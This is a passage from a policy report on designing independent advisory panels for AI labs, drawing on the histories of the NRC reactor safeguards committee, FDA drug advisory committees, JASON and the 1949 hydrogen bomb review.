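The committee could also give useful advice when experts disagreed. In 1964 it reviewed a proposed reactor at Malibu, California, where consultants disagreed about how high a tsunami might reach. The committee declined to choose between their estimates and asked for more work. It also advised the company to waterproof the emergency power supply and place it high enough to avoid flooding. Opponents stopped the plant for other reasons, mainly its earthquake design, but the advice addressed a real danger, since flooded emergency power was central to the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

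Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* defends the committee on different grounds, arguing that the staff, the commissioners and the committee form separate layers of judgement that protect licensing decisions from pressure. But Stein also recalls that in 2011 four commissioners complained to the White House that the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had intimidated the staff and the committee. If they were right, the committee's legal mandate did not prevent the head of the agency from pressuring it.

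Neither side has measured how much safer the reviews made American reactors. Nourbakhsh works for the committee and naturally lists its successes, while Emche and colleagues count hours and meetings, which are easier to count than prevented accidents. Both still find the committee most useful on new technology, and their agreement is significant given these different approaches. This is a reason for a lab to have its panel spend its time on a few unfamiliar decisions rather than require it to approve every product update.

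### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed a broad reform of the NRC. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) blamed an "overly risk-averse culture" for the agency's failure to license new reactors, and noted that only two reactors had begun construction and entered commercial operation since 1978. The order required the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum.

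Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, called this counterintuitive. He told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had added members and expertise because companies were proposing new designs. The order would force it to lose some of those members and their expertise.

The committee began applying the order in June 2025. It had about fifteen subcommittees in 2023, including several for particular designs. The NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026) lists three, which meet only to review specific issues. The committee still has plenty to do, since the same document assigns fourteen reactor projects to nine lead members. But it now considers existing reactors only when the commissioners refer a matter to it. As of January 2026, they had referred two matters: the restart of the Palisades plant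 in Michigan and the first power increases of a new kind.

In November the NRC moved to write these limits into its regulations. The new rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The rule would end automatic review of licence renewals for existing plants. Gayed reports that the NRC expects this to save 87.5 hours of review on each of 85 expected renewals, or about 7,400 hours in all. By the same estimates, ending the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research would save 73,100 hours, almost ten times as much.

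The change to renewals is fairly easy to defend, since many of the plants involved have run for decades. Stein writes that the law requires the committee to review renewals, but the statute covers construction permits, operating licences and amendments that the commissioners choose to refer. The loss of the research reviews is harder to judge, because they gave outside experts a chance to notice what the agency was failing to study.

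The rule also ends the committee's right to begin general reviews without the commissioners' approval, and it targets the 90-day deadline for answering the committee's recommendations. Kemeny's commission had wanted to relieve the committee of routine cases and give it more initiative, but the NRC is now removing both the routine cases and the initiative. Off-site emergency planning also falls outside the committee's scope, although pressure from the committee in 1966 led the AEC to study the subject and eventually add emergency planning requirements to its regulations.

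The official view of the rule is more favourable. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the rule directs the committee's expertise where it matters most. Greg Halnon, who chairs the committee, says it reflects the members' mission to advise on advanced reactors. His support is some evidence in the rule's favour, but the commissioners who made the rule also decide whether to reappoint him.

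The committee still reviews new reactors, which is its most important work. In October 2026 it reported on an application to build four gas-cooled reactors beside a chemical plant in Texas. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), the committee reviewed only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" safety topics. The president could shrink the committee by executive order, but he could not end its review of new reactors while the 1957 law remained in force. Congress could end that review by changing the law. In July, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) reported that Democrats were objecting to a bill that would restrict such reviews.

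### What a private lab could copy

No statute requires an AI lab to consult a panel, so a lab would have to create the panel's rights itself. It could write them into a charter and into contracts that guarantee each member a fixed term and pay. This would make the panel harder to dissolve during a controversy, as Google dissolved its council, but the lab could usually still rewrite the charter. To limit this, it could require the consent of a body outside management for any change. At Anthropic this body might be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee.

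The Fermi case is a further reason to send the panel's letter directly to such a body, as Transluce will do with its findings at OpenAI. The AEC could withhold its advisers' report because it controlled every copy. A lab has good reasons to delay publishing details of an unreleased model, but they don't justify keeping the advice from its own directors. The lab could also promise a written answer within a fixed time. For an urgent decision, the deadline would have to be hours or days instead of the 90 days the NRC's commissioners had, and a lab could commit to answering by then without agreeing to follow the advice.

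A lab should also make consultation compulsory for a short list of decisions, such as the first large-scale internal use of a model that is much better at AI research. It is hard to decide which cases are new enough to count, and if a project's managers decide, they can call a worrying model a routine upgrade. The reactor committee has also found important problems in familiar technology. Its members were the first to raise concerns that chemical reactions and fibrous debris could clog the screens protecting a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. This is another reason to let a lab's panel raise concerns without being asked, as the EU's scientific panel can.

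Some of the committee's technical advice might also be useful to AI labs. For reactors with little operating experience, its members have suggested limiting how quickly the operator raises the power and running focused tests during the first period of use. A lab could similarly start with fewer copies of a model and narrower permissions, then expand both as evidence accumulates.

Other advantages of the reactor committee are much harder to reproduce. A company cannot legally build a reactor without a licence, so it has to wait for the committee's report. An AI lab can usually start using a model internally whenever it likes. If it broke a promise to consult the panel first, the members could protest, resign or perhaps sue, but probably only after the decision had taken effect.

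The reactor committee also starts from a long evaluation by the NRC's staff, who do not work for the company seeking the licence. A lab's panel would normally start from an evaluation by the lab's own employees. Embedded evaluators could supply an independent evaluation, but only if they had examined the model before the panel met.

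## What do the FDA's committees show about whether advice is followed?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. It has much more freedom than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over when to consult its outside experts. Its committees also vote in public, so researchers can compare hundreds of recommendations with what the agency later did. The FDA has usually acted as its committees advised, though it might have made many of the same decisions without them. It has also consulted them less and less over time.

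### How a drug committee works

The FDA had 31 standing advisory committees ("adcomms") in 2022 (Schneider, 2022, *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*). Many cover one field of medicine, such as cancer. Permanent members generally serve for several years, and the FDA adds temporary voting members who know about the subject of a particular meeting (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*).

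The FDA division reviewing a drug usually decides whether to convene a committee, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. The law limits this freedom only slightly. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, notes that before approving a drug that nobody has marketed before, the FDA must either refer it to a committee or explain in writing why not.

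If the division wants advice, its staff first review the company's application and choose the questions they want help with. The agency then posts background documents online, often only two days before the meeting. Members of the public can send comments. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reported that for one meeting in November 2020, the FDA promised to forward comments to the committee if they arrived two weeks ahead, and to consider later ones itself.

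At the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff present their evidence, and the committee discusses the agency's questions. Members usually then vote on some of these questions and explain their votes. Federal law requires open meetings except in unusual circumstances, so the public sometimes learns of trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. A lab's panel, by contrast, would normally hold closed meetings.

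The FDA may disregard the committee's vote when it makes its decision. When it approves a drug that a committee has voted against, it does not usually explain why it disagrees, as Craven reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (2022).

### How often the agency agrees with its advisers

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. It compares each committee's majority vote, taken from the minutes, with what the FDA did afterwards. At more than half of the meetings (219), the committee voted on whether to approve a new drug for the first time. At others, it considered new uses for existing drugs, safety measures such as stronger warnings, or whether to withdraw an approval. At 82 meetings, the committee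 did not vote on any regulatory action.

The researchers compared 298 votes with the FDA's actions, after leaving out ties, votes that a later vote replaced and a few unclear cases. By 30 November 2022, the agency had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88%. For first approvals, the share depends a good deal on when it is measured.

| First approvals | Approved after a yes vote | Not approved after a no vote | Overall agreement |
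|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) | 185 of 215 (86%) |
| By 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The FDA kept approving drugs from both groups over time, which increased its agreement with the yes votes, reduced its agreement with the no votes, and left the total almost unchanged. Approval five years after a no vote does not necessarily mean the FDA ignored the advice, because the company may have run another trial in the meantime. The one-year figures are the better guide for a lab in a critical window, since they better reflect how the agency acted on the evidence its advisers had seen.

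An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), found less agreement. The FDA followed 78% of the recommendations from 376 voting meetings held from 2008 to 2015. When it departed from them, it was stricter than its advisers three times out of four. Daval and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the disagreements that remained by 2022 were approvals after a no vote.

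Most of this apparent conflict over strictness comes from how long the studies followed the FDA's decisions. Zhang and colleagues checked only one year after each vote. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 29 of the 48 new products that Zhang and colleagues counted as not approved after a yes vote later won approval. Daval and colleagues' one-year figures show the same pattern, with 22 drugs held back after a yes vote and only 8 approved after a no vote.

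The length of follow-up explains less of the difference between 78% and 88%. Some of the difference comes from safety votes. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA had not followed 13 of 27 safety votes, nearly always because it had not taken the recommended measure within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time, found that it had departed from only 3 of 26. Zhang's study also covered some medical devices and began two years earlier, and the two teams used different rules to reduce a day of discussion to a single yes or no. In both studies, the FDA agreed with its advisers in roughly four out of five cases or more.

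### Fewer cases reach a committee

The FDA referred 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee first, and 59% of those it approved in 2011. By 2021 the share had fallen to 6%. These figures come from another study by Daval and colleagues, published in 2022, of 482 newly approved drugs. Committees had reviewed 114 of them and voted against 10.

Those percentages leave out drugs that the FDA rejected, so the number of meetings is also useful. Drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, counting meetings of every kind. The number of meetings with a vote on a first approval fell from 26 to 8 over the same period.

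Daval and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the decline in meetings. Preparing for a meeting takes a lot of work, and the FDA may have become more selective or come to rely more on its own reviewers. The pandemic disrupted the agency, but the decline had begun well before then, and the FDA could hold meetings online. If the FDA had been dropping only the easy cases, the remaining votes might have produced more disagreement. The rate of agreement stayed fairly steady, but this is weak evidence because there were so few meetings a year.

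The FDA's legal duty to give reasons did not prevent the decline in referrals. As Craven notes, the agency has offered only a "broad rationale" for not referring drugs, and the researchers questioned whether it has stable criteria. A lab that promised only to explain why it had not consulted its panel could also come to consult it less often.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

A committee could match the FDA's decisions 88% of the time without changing any of them. If a drug works well in two large trials and has few side effects, the FDA's staff, the advisers and most doctors would all favour approving it. The committee's vote would count as followed advice, although the agency would have approved the drug without it.

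In July 2025, for example, advisers voted 10–1 that two companies had not shown that the antipsychotic Rexulti worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA rejected the application in September. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* reports that the trial results were mixed. The vote may therefore have determined the FDA's decision or merely confirmed what the staff already thought.

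The figures also depend on which drugs the FDA refers to its committees. It tends to consult them when a decision is difficult or a drug is of a new type. This probably makes the committees more useful than if the agency referred drugs at random, but it also means nobody knows how often advisers would have disagreed with the FDA about the drugs they never saw. An agency could keep its agreement rate high by not consulting its advisers when it expected them to disagree.

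The FDA also writes the questions its committees vote on. In September 2021 its vaccine committee voted against a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for everyone aged 16 and over. According to Schneider, the FDA then added a question that had not been on the agenda, about a third dose for people aged 65 and over and those at high risk, and the committee voted yes. The question was reasonable, since those people had more to gain from another dose. But when the FDA later extended third doses to more people, it did not reconvene the committee, which had opposed a broader programme.

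Some evidence suggests that the committees' advice influences the FDA. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no. Six drugs received a no at one meeting and a yes at a later one, and the FDA approved all six after the second vote. Weak evidence for a drug could have caused both the no vote and the delay, so these figures don't prove influence. But KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who says it is "extremely useful" for staff to hear other experts before they decide. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, adds that the FDA often uses committees to help settle disagreements among its staff. Advice could easily change the outcome in those cases, because the agency has not yet decided.

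Advisers can also disagree with the FDA's staff. In July 2026 a committee voted 10–3 for RP1, a melanoma treatment that the FDA had already rejected twice. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reports that FDA scientists still had concerns about it.

### Aducanumab

The best-known case of rejected advice concerns aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024), Biogen ran two large trials with the same entry criteria and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail. Six months later, the company announced that the prediction had been wrong. In one trial, EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In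 the other, ENGAGE, the drug had made no significant difference.

After Biogen applied for approval, the FDA convened its committee on nervous system drugs on 6 November 2020. Agency staff and Biogen worked together on the briefing document. Congressional investigators later found that it did not adequately reflect disagreement inside the FDA, as Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) reports. The committee did hear from one of the dissenters, FDA statistician Tristan Massie, who saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug slowed the disease, according to RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation.

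The FDA's questions favoured the drug. In its *Draft Questions* (2020), the first voting question was whether EMERGE provided strong evidence of effectiveness when "viewed independently and without regard for" the failed trial. The advisers refused to treat the trials separately. On the last question, whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked, ten voted no and one was uncertain. Members also accused the agency of presenting the analyses in a biased way, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020). The loaded wording had little effect on these advisers, who could see both trials and hear from a sceptic on the FDA's staff.

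The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021, but on different grounds. Under its accelerated approval rules, the FDA can approve a drug shown to change a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, a memo to the committee's chair, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office argued that this was enough, but acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval (Dunn, 2021).

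Strictly speaking, the agency didn't contradict the vote. The advisers had said that the trials did not show a benefit to patients, and the FDA used an approval route that did not yet require proof of one. The theory behind the decision had some merit, since lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, later slowed decline by 27% in a large trial. But patients in ENGAGE had lost amyloid without benefiting. Experts could reasonably have disagreed about whether less plaque would mean slower decline, and the FDA had seven months after the November meeting to ask its own committee.

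Three of the advisers resigned. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the two studies by Daval and colleagues, so he has a personal stake in the subject, though the studies rely on public votes and approvals that anyone can check. After an 18-month investigation, the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) noted that the FDA had approved the drug even though its own biostatisticians had concerns and its advisers had not recommended it.

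The drug sold poorly. Several large hospital systems declined to offer it, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered it only for patients in approved studies. Biogen discontinued it in January 2024, citing other priorities and denying any concern about safety or effectiveness. The committee's vote was public, so the hospitals and Medicare could consider it before making their decisions, though it is hard to say how much it influenced them. If a lab overrules a private panel and starts using a model internally, there may be no other group able to refuse the model.

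### The committees since 2025

Under President Trump's second administration, the FDA at first moved to abandon committee votes on individual drugs. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said that meetings on individual drugs were "a tremendous amount of work" and that he didn't think they were needed. He preferred to consult committees on general questions, such as how to measure whether drugs for a particular disease work. He also argued that the meetings were redundant because the FDA was now publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that the meetings invite advice before the FDA decides, whereas the letters only explain a decision it has already made.

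In 2022, Marty Makary criticised the FDA for approving COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee. After he became the agency's commissioner, he partly replaced its committees with panels of scientists he had chosen himself, many of whom shared his views. People may value outside advice less when they are the ones who have to consider it.

The FDA also agreed with its advisers less often in 2025. It went against three of that year's seven votes, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024, according to a count by the bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. In two of the three cases, the agency granted approval after a no vote. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the old rate of agreement will last under new leaders.

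No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and the spring of 2026. Makary resigned in May, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings. In June a committee unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had refused in February to review (Alvarado, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, 2026). In July the committee on cell and gene therapies voted 9–3 against a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and voted on RP1 the next day.

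The FDA had let its pool of advisers shrink in the meantime. The cell and gene therapy committee had only four standing members that summer, BioSpace reported, and the agency could wait until two days before a meeting to name the attendees. Some of its choices were contentious. A panel on peptides, a group of unapproved drugs, was to include people who promoted them. On 30 September, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work. Diamantas has since resigned too, effective 4 December, and Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner will replace him. The revival may well continue, but it has depended heavily on who runs the agency.

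### Lessons for a lab that chooses when to ask

A lab with a standing panel would have at least as much discretion as the FDA over what to ask its advisers. It could truthfully announce that it had followed the panel's advice nine times out of ten, while never asking about the models that worried its staff most. A short list of compulsory consultations, as the reactor committee's history suggests, would help. The lab should also publish, or at least report to its directors, how many decisions met the criteria for consultation and how many of those went to the panel. A fall from 55% to 6% would then be visible within a year or two, rather than a decade later when academics counted the cases.

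Daval, Kesselheim and a colleague have proposed similar reforms for the FDA. They want the agency to explain when it will convene a committee, publish its questions in advance, standardise some of them and give public reasons when it rejects advice. One standard question for a lab's panel could be whether to go ahead with the plan now and, if not, what would have to change first. Panel members should also be free to rewrite a question they think is misleading.

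Aducanumab also suggests that if the lab wants to go ahead on grounds the panel has not considered, it should go back to the panel. Suppose the advisers say that the tests don't rule out misalignment, and managers use the model anyway because they trust their monitoring to catch bad behaviour. The managers might be right, but the advisers have given no opinion on the monitoring. A second call could take an hour or two, and the lab would learn whether its new argument convinces anyone outside the lab.

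A lab could also find out whether its panel changes decisions, which the studies of the FDA could not do. Before each consultation, the responsible executives would write down what they intended to do and how confident they were, and give this to the board but not the panel. After several decisions, the board could see how often the advice had changed the plan. If it never had, the board would need to ask whether the panel was hearing about the difficult cases and whether management was listening.

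## What do JASON and the 1949 hydrogen bomb review show about advising on classified work?

Unlike the FDA's committees, a lab's panel would have to work in private, and some of the information it needed might be classified. The United States has long asked outside scientists for advice under such conditions. In 1949 one such committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Another group, JASON, has spent its summers since 1960 studying military and intelligence problems. Both groups gave officials unwelcome advice, and both depended on access that officials could cut off.

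### How a security clearance works

In the United States, a person seeking a security clearance needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a company already approved for classified work. The candidate fills in a long form about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers and, for a top secret clearance, interview the candidate and people who know them. Officials then decide whether giving the candidate access is clearly consistent with national security, and they are supposed to refuse if in doubt.

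People with a clearance may see classified information only if they need it for a particular task, a rule known as "need to know". Agencies keep the most sensitive material in compartments, each with its own list of approved people, so a scientist with a top secret clearance may know nothing about a programme in the same building. According to a Pentagon notice reproduced in Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), the contractor that supports JASON must manage clearances for compartmented intelligence and special access programmes, track classified documents, and maintain a secure facility where members can use them.

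A top secret clearance often takes more than six months. Officials can sometimes grant temporary access sooner, though usually not to the most sensitive compartments. A lab that started looking for experts during a critical period would therefore have to choose from people who already had clearances.

The agency that granted a clearance can suspend it at once and revoke it later, usually after giving reasons and hearing an appeal. The president can also revoke clearances directly, as Donald Trump did to about 50 former officials in January 2025. An adviser who loses a clearance is unlikely to get it back in court, since the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to one.

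### Which of a lab's secrets are classified?

Most of what a lab's panel would read is not classified. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which includes work that companies do for it under contract. A lab's weights, training methods and unpublished test results are normally trade secrets, even though a thief could do more harm with the weights of a powerful model than with many classified documents. The lab protects these secrets by contract and, within the limits of export law, can show them to anyone it chooses. Advisers judging a few transcripts in which a model concealed its actions could read every line without a clearance.

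There are exceptions. An intelligence agency might warn a lab that foreign spies had got into its systems, or a military customer might run the lab's model on secret data. Nuclear weapons are a special case because US law restricts information about their design from the moment anyone, even a private company, creates it. Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, test its models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Advisers without clearances probably couldn't see the details of such tests.

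A lab could handle these cases by including a few people with security clearances on its panel. They could not tell the other members what they had read, but they could say whether it changed their advice. This arrangement would stop working if the government classified AI research much more widely, as it did with nuclear physics in the 1940s, because officials would then decide who could advise the lab.

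### How JASON works

About 20 physicists founded JASON in January 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes its members as mostly academic scientists, all with top secret clearances. JASON's management invites new members, who may stay as long as they like unless it asks them to leave. The Pentagon itself chooses most of its other scientific advisers, often from the defence industry.

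A study begins when a government agency, called the sponsor, brings JASON a question. JASON and the sponsor refine the question until it is specific enough to answer. At a spring meeting in Washington, the members set the agenda for the summer, when they gather in La Jolla, California, for about six weeks. They work from equations and scientific first principles, argue at length and write a report. JASON gives technical answers and stays out of policy, so it might tell a general that a weapon will not work, but it would not say whether the country should want the weapon.

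The sponsor of a JASON study owns the report, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*. In 2011 between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified. Sponsors can also withhold unclassified ones. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, refused to release an unclassified JASON report called "Counterspace", arguing that it was part of the agency's internal deliberations and contained export-controlled information, the Federation of American Scientists reported.

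Some of JASON's advice has been unwelcome. The army wanted an electric rail gun for its tanks, but JASON found that making one small enough would take too many improbable breakthroughs, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme. Another JASON study helped to defeat the George W. Bush administration's plan for a new nuclear warhead. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion". But sponsors also said they don't ask JASON unless they really want the answer. JASON doesn't formally track what happens to its advice, and much of it goes into classified programmes, so it is hard to say how often the advice changes anything.

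JASON works faster than the National Academy of Sciences, whose reports can take years, but it usually needs months. In 2019 Congress asked for a study of ageing plutonium that was too broad to finish in one summer, so the NNSA, JASON and congressional staff agreed to start with a short letter report and decide later whether a full study was necessary. Even the letter report would take too long for a lab that had to make a decision within a week.

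Part of the difficulty is that members have other jobs. JASON paid them $850 a day in 2004, a tenth of what they could have earned as consultants to industry, and some now come for only part of the summer. Other members dislike this because the work depends on long arguments among people who know one another. An incoming head of JASON had been a member for 14 years and said it took that long to learn how things were done. Advisers whom a lab convened once a year would have much less shared experience.

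### Two attempts to cut JASON off

Late in 2001 DARPA, which had funded much of JASON's work for four decades, told the group to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused, saying the three did not meet its standards, and DARPA cancelled the contract. A spokesperson said JASON had too many physicists and had failed to adapt to the end of the cold war, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). Several members thought the agency really wanted some control over their agenda.

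DARPA had a reasonable concern about the number of physicists in JASON, who still made up half the group in 2011. But this was a better reason to ask JASON to recruit more widely than to tell it whom to recruit. DARPA also had more power over the group than its $1.5 million contract suggests, because other agencies funded JASON through the same contract.

Friends inside the government lobbied for JASON, and Representative Rush Holt asked congressional committees to fund it. *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (Physics Today, 2002) reports that the Pentagon office above DARPA signed a new $3.3 million contract in May 2002. JASON kept the right to choose its members, but it had spent months not knowing whether it would survive.

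The second attempt came in 2019 and involved no demand about members. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the Pentagon had an umbrella contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that manages JASON, under which any agency could order a study. On 28 March, three days before that contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new one. It said that it needed only one study and that another umbrella contract would not make economic sense. JASON normally did 10 to 15 studies a year and could not operate on one, and agencies that still wanted its advice no longer had a way to buy it.

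The Pentagon office responsible refused to discuss its reasons with Aftergood. He suspected that officials had tired of JASON's bluntness. "They were offering the opposite of cheerleading," he said in WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. His explanation is speculation, but the official one isn't very convincing either, since the other agencies paid for their own studies.

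This time the NNSA, which wanted studies of the nuclear stockpile, offered JASON an eight-month contract on similar terms. The offer came on 25 April, days before JASON's money would run out, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). Members of Congress from both parties protested to the Pentagon. In December Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, as the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported. The NNSA extended its own contract by up to a year while the Pentagon made that arrangement, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. The Pentagon still requested no money for JASON in the next budget, so Congress added $3 million.

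JASON now has about 70 members, and the Pentagon is paying for it again. In March 2026 the department ordered another year of management support, worth up to $7.0 million through February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks federal contracts. The larger contract, under which several agencies commission studies, was less secure. The Pentagon had extended it by five months, to 27 August 2026, and a May notice, summarised in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, invited research organisations to express interest in taking over the work. JASON has outlasted two sponsors that tried to drop it, but it still needs the Pentagon to approve a new contract every few years.

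### The plutonium report

The NNSA saved JASON in 2019, but in 2026 it tried to keep one of the group's findings from the public. Congress had commissioned a new JASON study of the plutonium cores, or pits, of US nuclear weapons, and the group completed it in March. The Union of Concerned Scientists requested the summary under freedom of information law. Its *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reports that the NNSA blacked out all the text, although the document was marked unclassified.

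The NNSA released the summary on 7 August, about three weeks after the group had complained publicly, but it has withheld the full report. In the summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not cast doubt on how the weapons would perform today. This was awkward for the NNSA, which has cited ageing to justify making new pits. One of the two planned factories has a provisional cost of $25 billion, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026).

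The Union of Concerned Scientists overstated the case when it said in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that the study reaffirmed the group's opposition to the programme. JASON also recommended establishing the capacity to make pits, in case ageing caused problems later, and in 2019 it had urged the government to resume production "expeditiously". The summary contained something useful to both sides, which was a good reason to publish it. A lab's panel could easily produce a similarly mixed report, and if the report stayed private, managers could quote only the parts that suited them.

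### The hydrogen bomb review

The 1949 committee worked much faster than JASON and took on a broader question. Congress had created the General Advisory Committee in 1946 to give the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) scientific advice. All nine members had led scientific or technical work on major wartime projects. The chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bombs. The other members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi and the president of Harvard, James Conant.

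On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss, Senator Brien McMahon and others wanted to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, as fast as possible. Scientists expected it to be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs used in 1945. According to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the AEC called a special meeting of its advisers and asked them whether the country would use such a weapon if it could be built, and how its military value would compare with that of existing bombs.

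Eight members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, with Glenn Seaborg away in Europe. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the diplomat George Kennan, intelligence staff and two physicists who knew the weapons work well. Their report is dated 30 October. The members could work this quickly because they already had clearances and had been advising on the weapons programme for almost three years.

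The General Advisory Committee (1949) first said it wanted the AEC to study how to make more nuclear material, develop atomic weapons for battlefield use, and test "boosted" bombs, in which a small fusion reaction makes a fission bomb more efficient. It then judged that only exploding a Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, would settle whether a design worked, and that many tests might be needed. Even so, the members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years.

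All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, said the United States should never make it, because there was no limit to its power and it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Rabi, condemned it just as strongly, but wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Both groups argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the existing stockpile of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

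The five AEC commissioners disagreed. In their November memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the chairman, David Lilienthal, and two others recommended against building the weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to proceed with the bomb with the military's agreement. The commissioners gave Truman their advisers' report along with the memorandum. The AEC was much less open seven years later, when it kept its reactor committee's doubts about Fermi 1 from Congress.

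Commissioner Henry Smyth, a physicist, argued that a decision not to build the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. This is a good argument for pausing in many critical windows, since a lab can usually resume a training run later. Dean answered that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. A lab with a close competitor would hear the same objection, which has some merit because the lab may not be able to regain a lost lead.

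The committee reconsidered in early December, and no member wanted to change his view. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss separately urged the bomb's development at the "highest priority". On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that he had told the AEC to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. Consulting the advisers had hardly delayed the decision, since they took two days and the president took three months.

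### Was the committee right?

The committee's technical forecast was good. In November 1952, three years after the report, the United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 10 megatons. The six members of the majority were less accurate about the Soviet Union. They had written that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade, but the Soviets tested one in November 1955.

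Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have carried on regardless, and that the United States would have begun a crash programme after the Soviets tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953.

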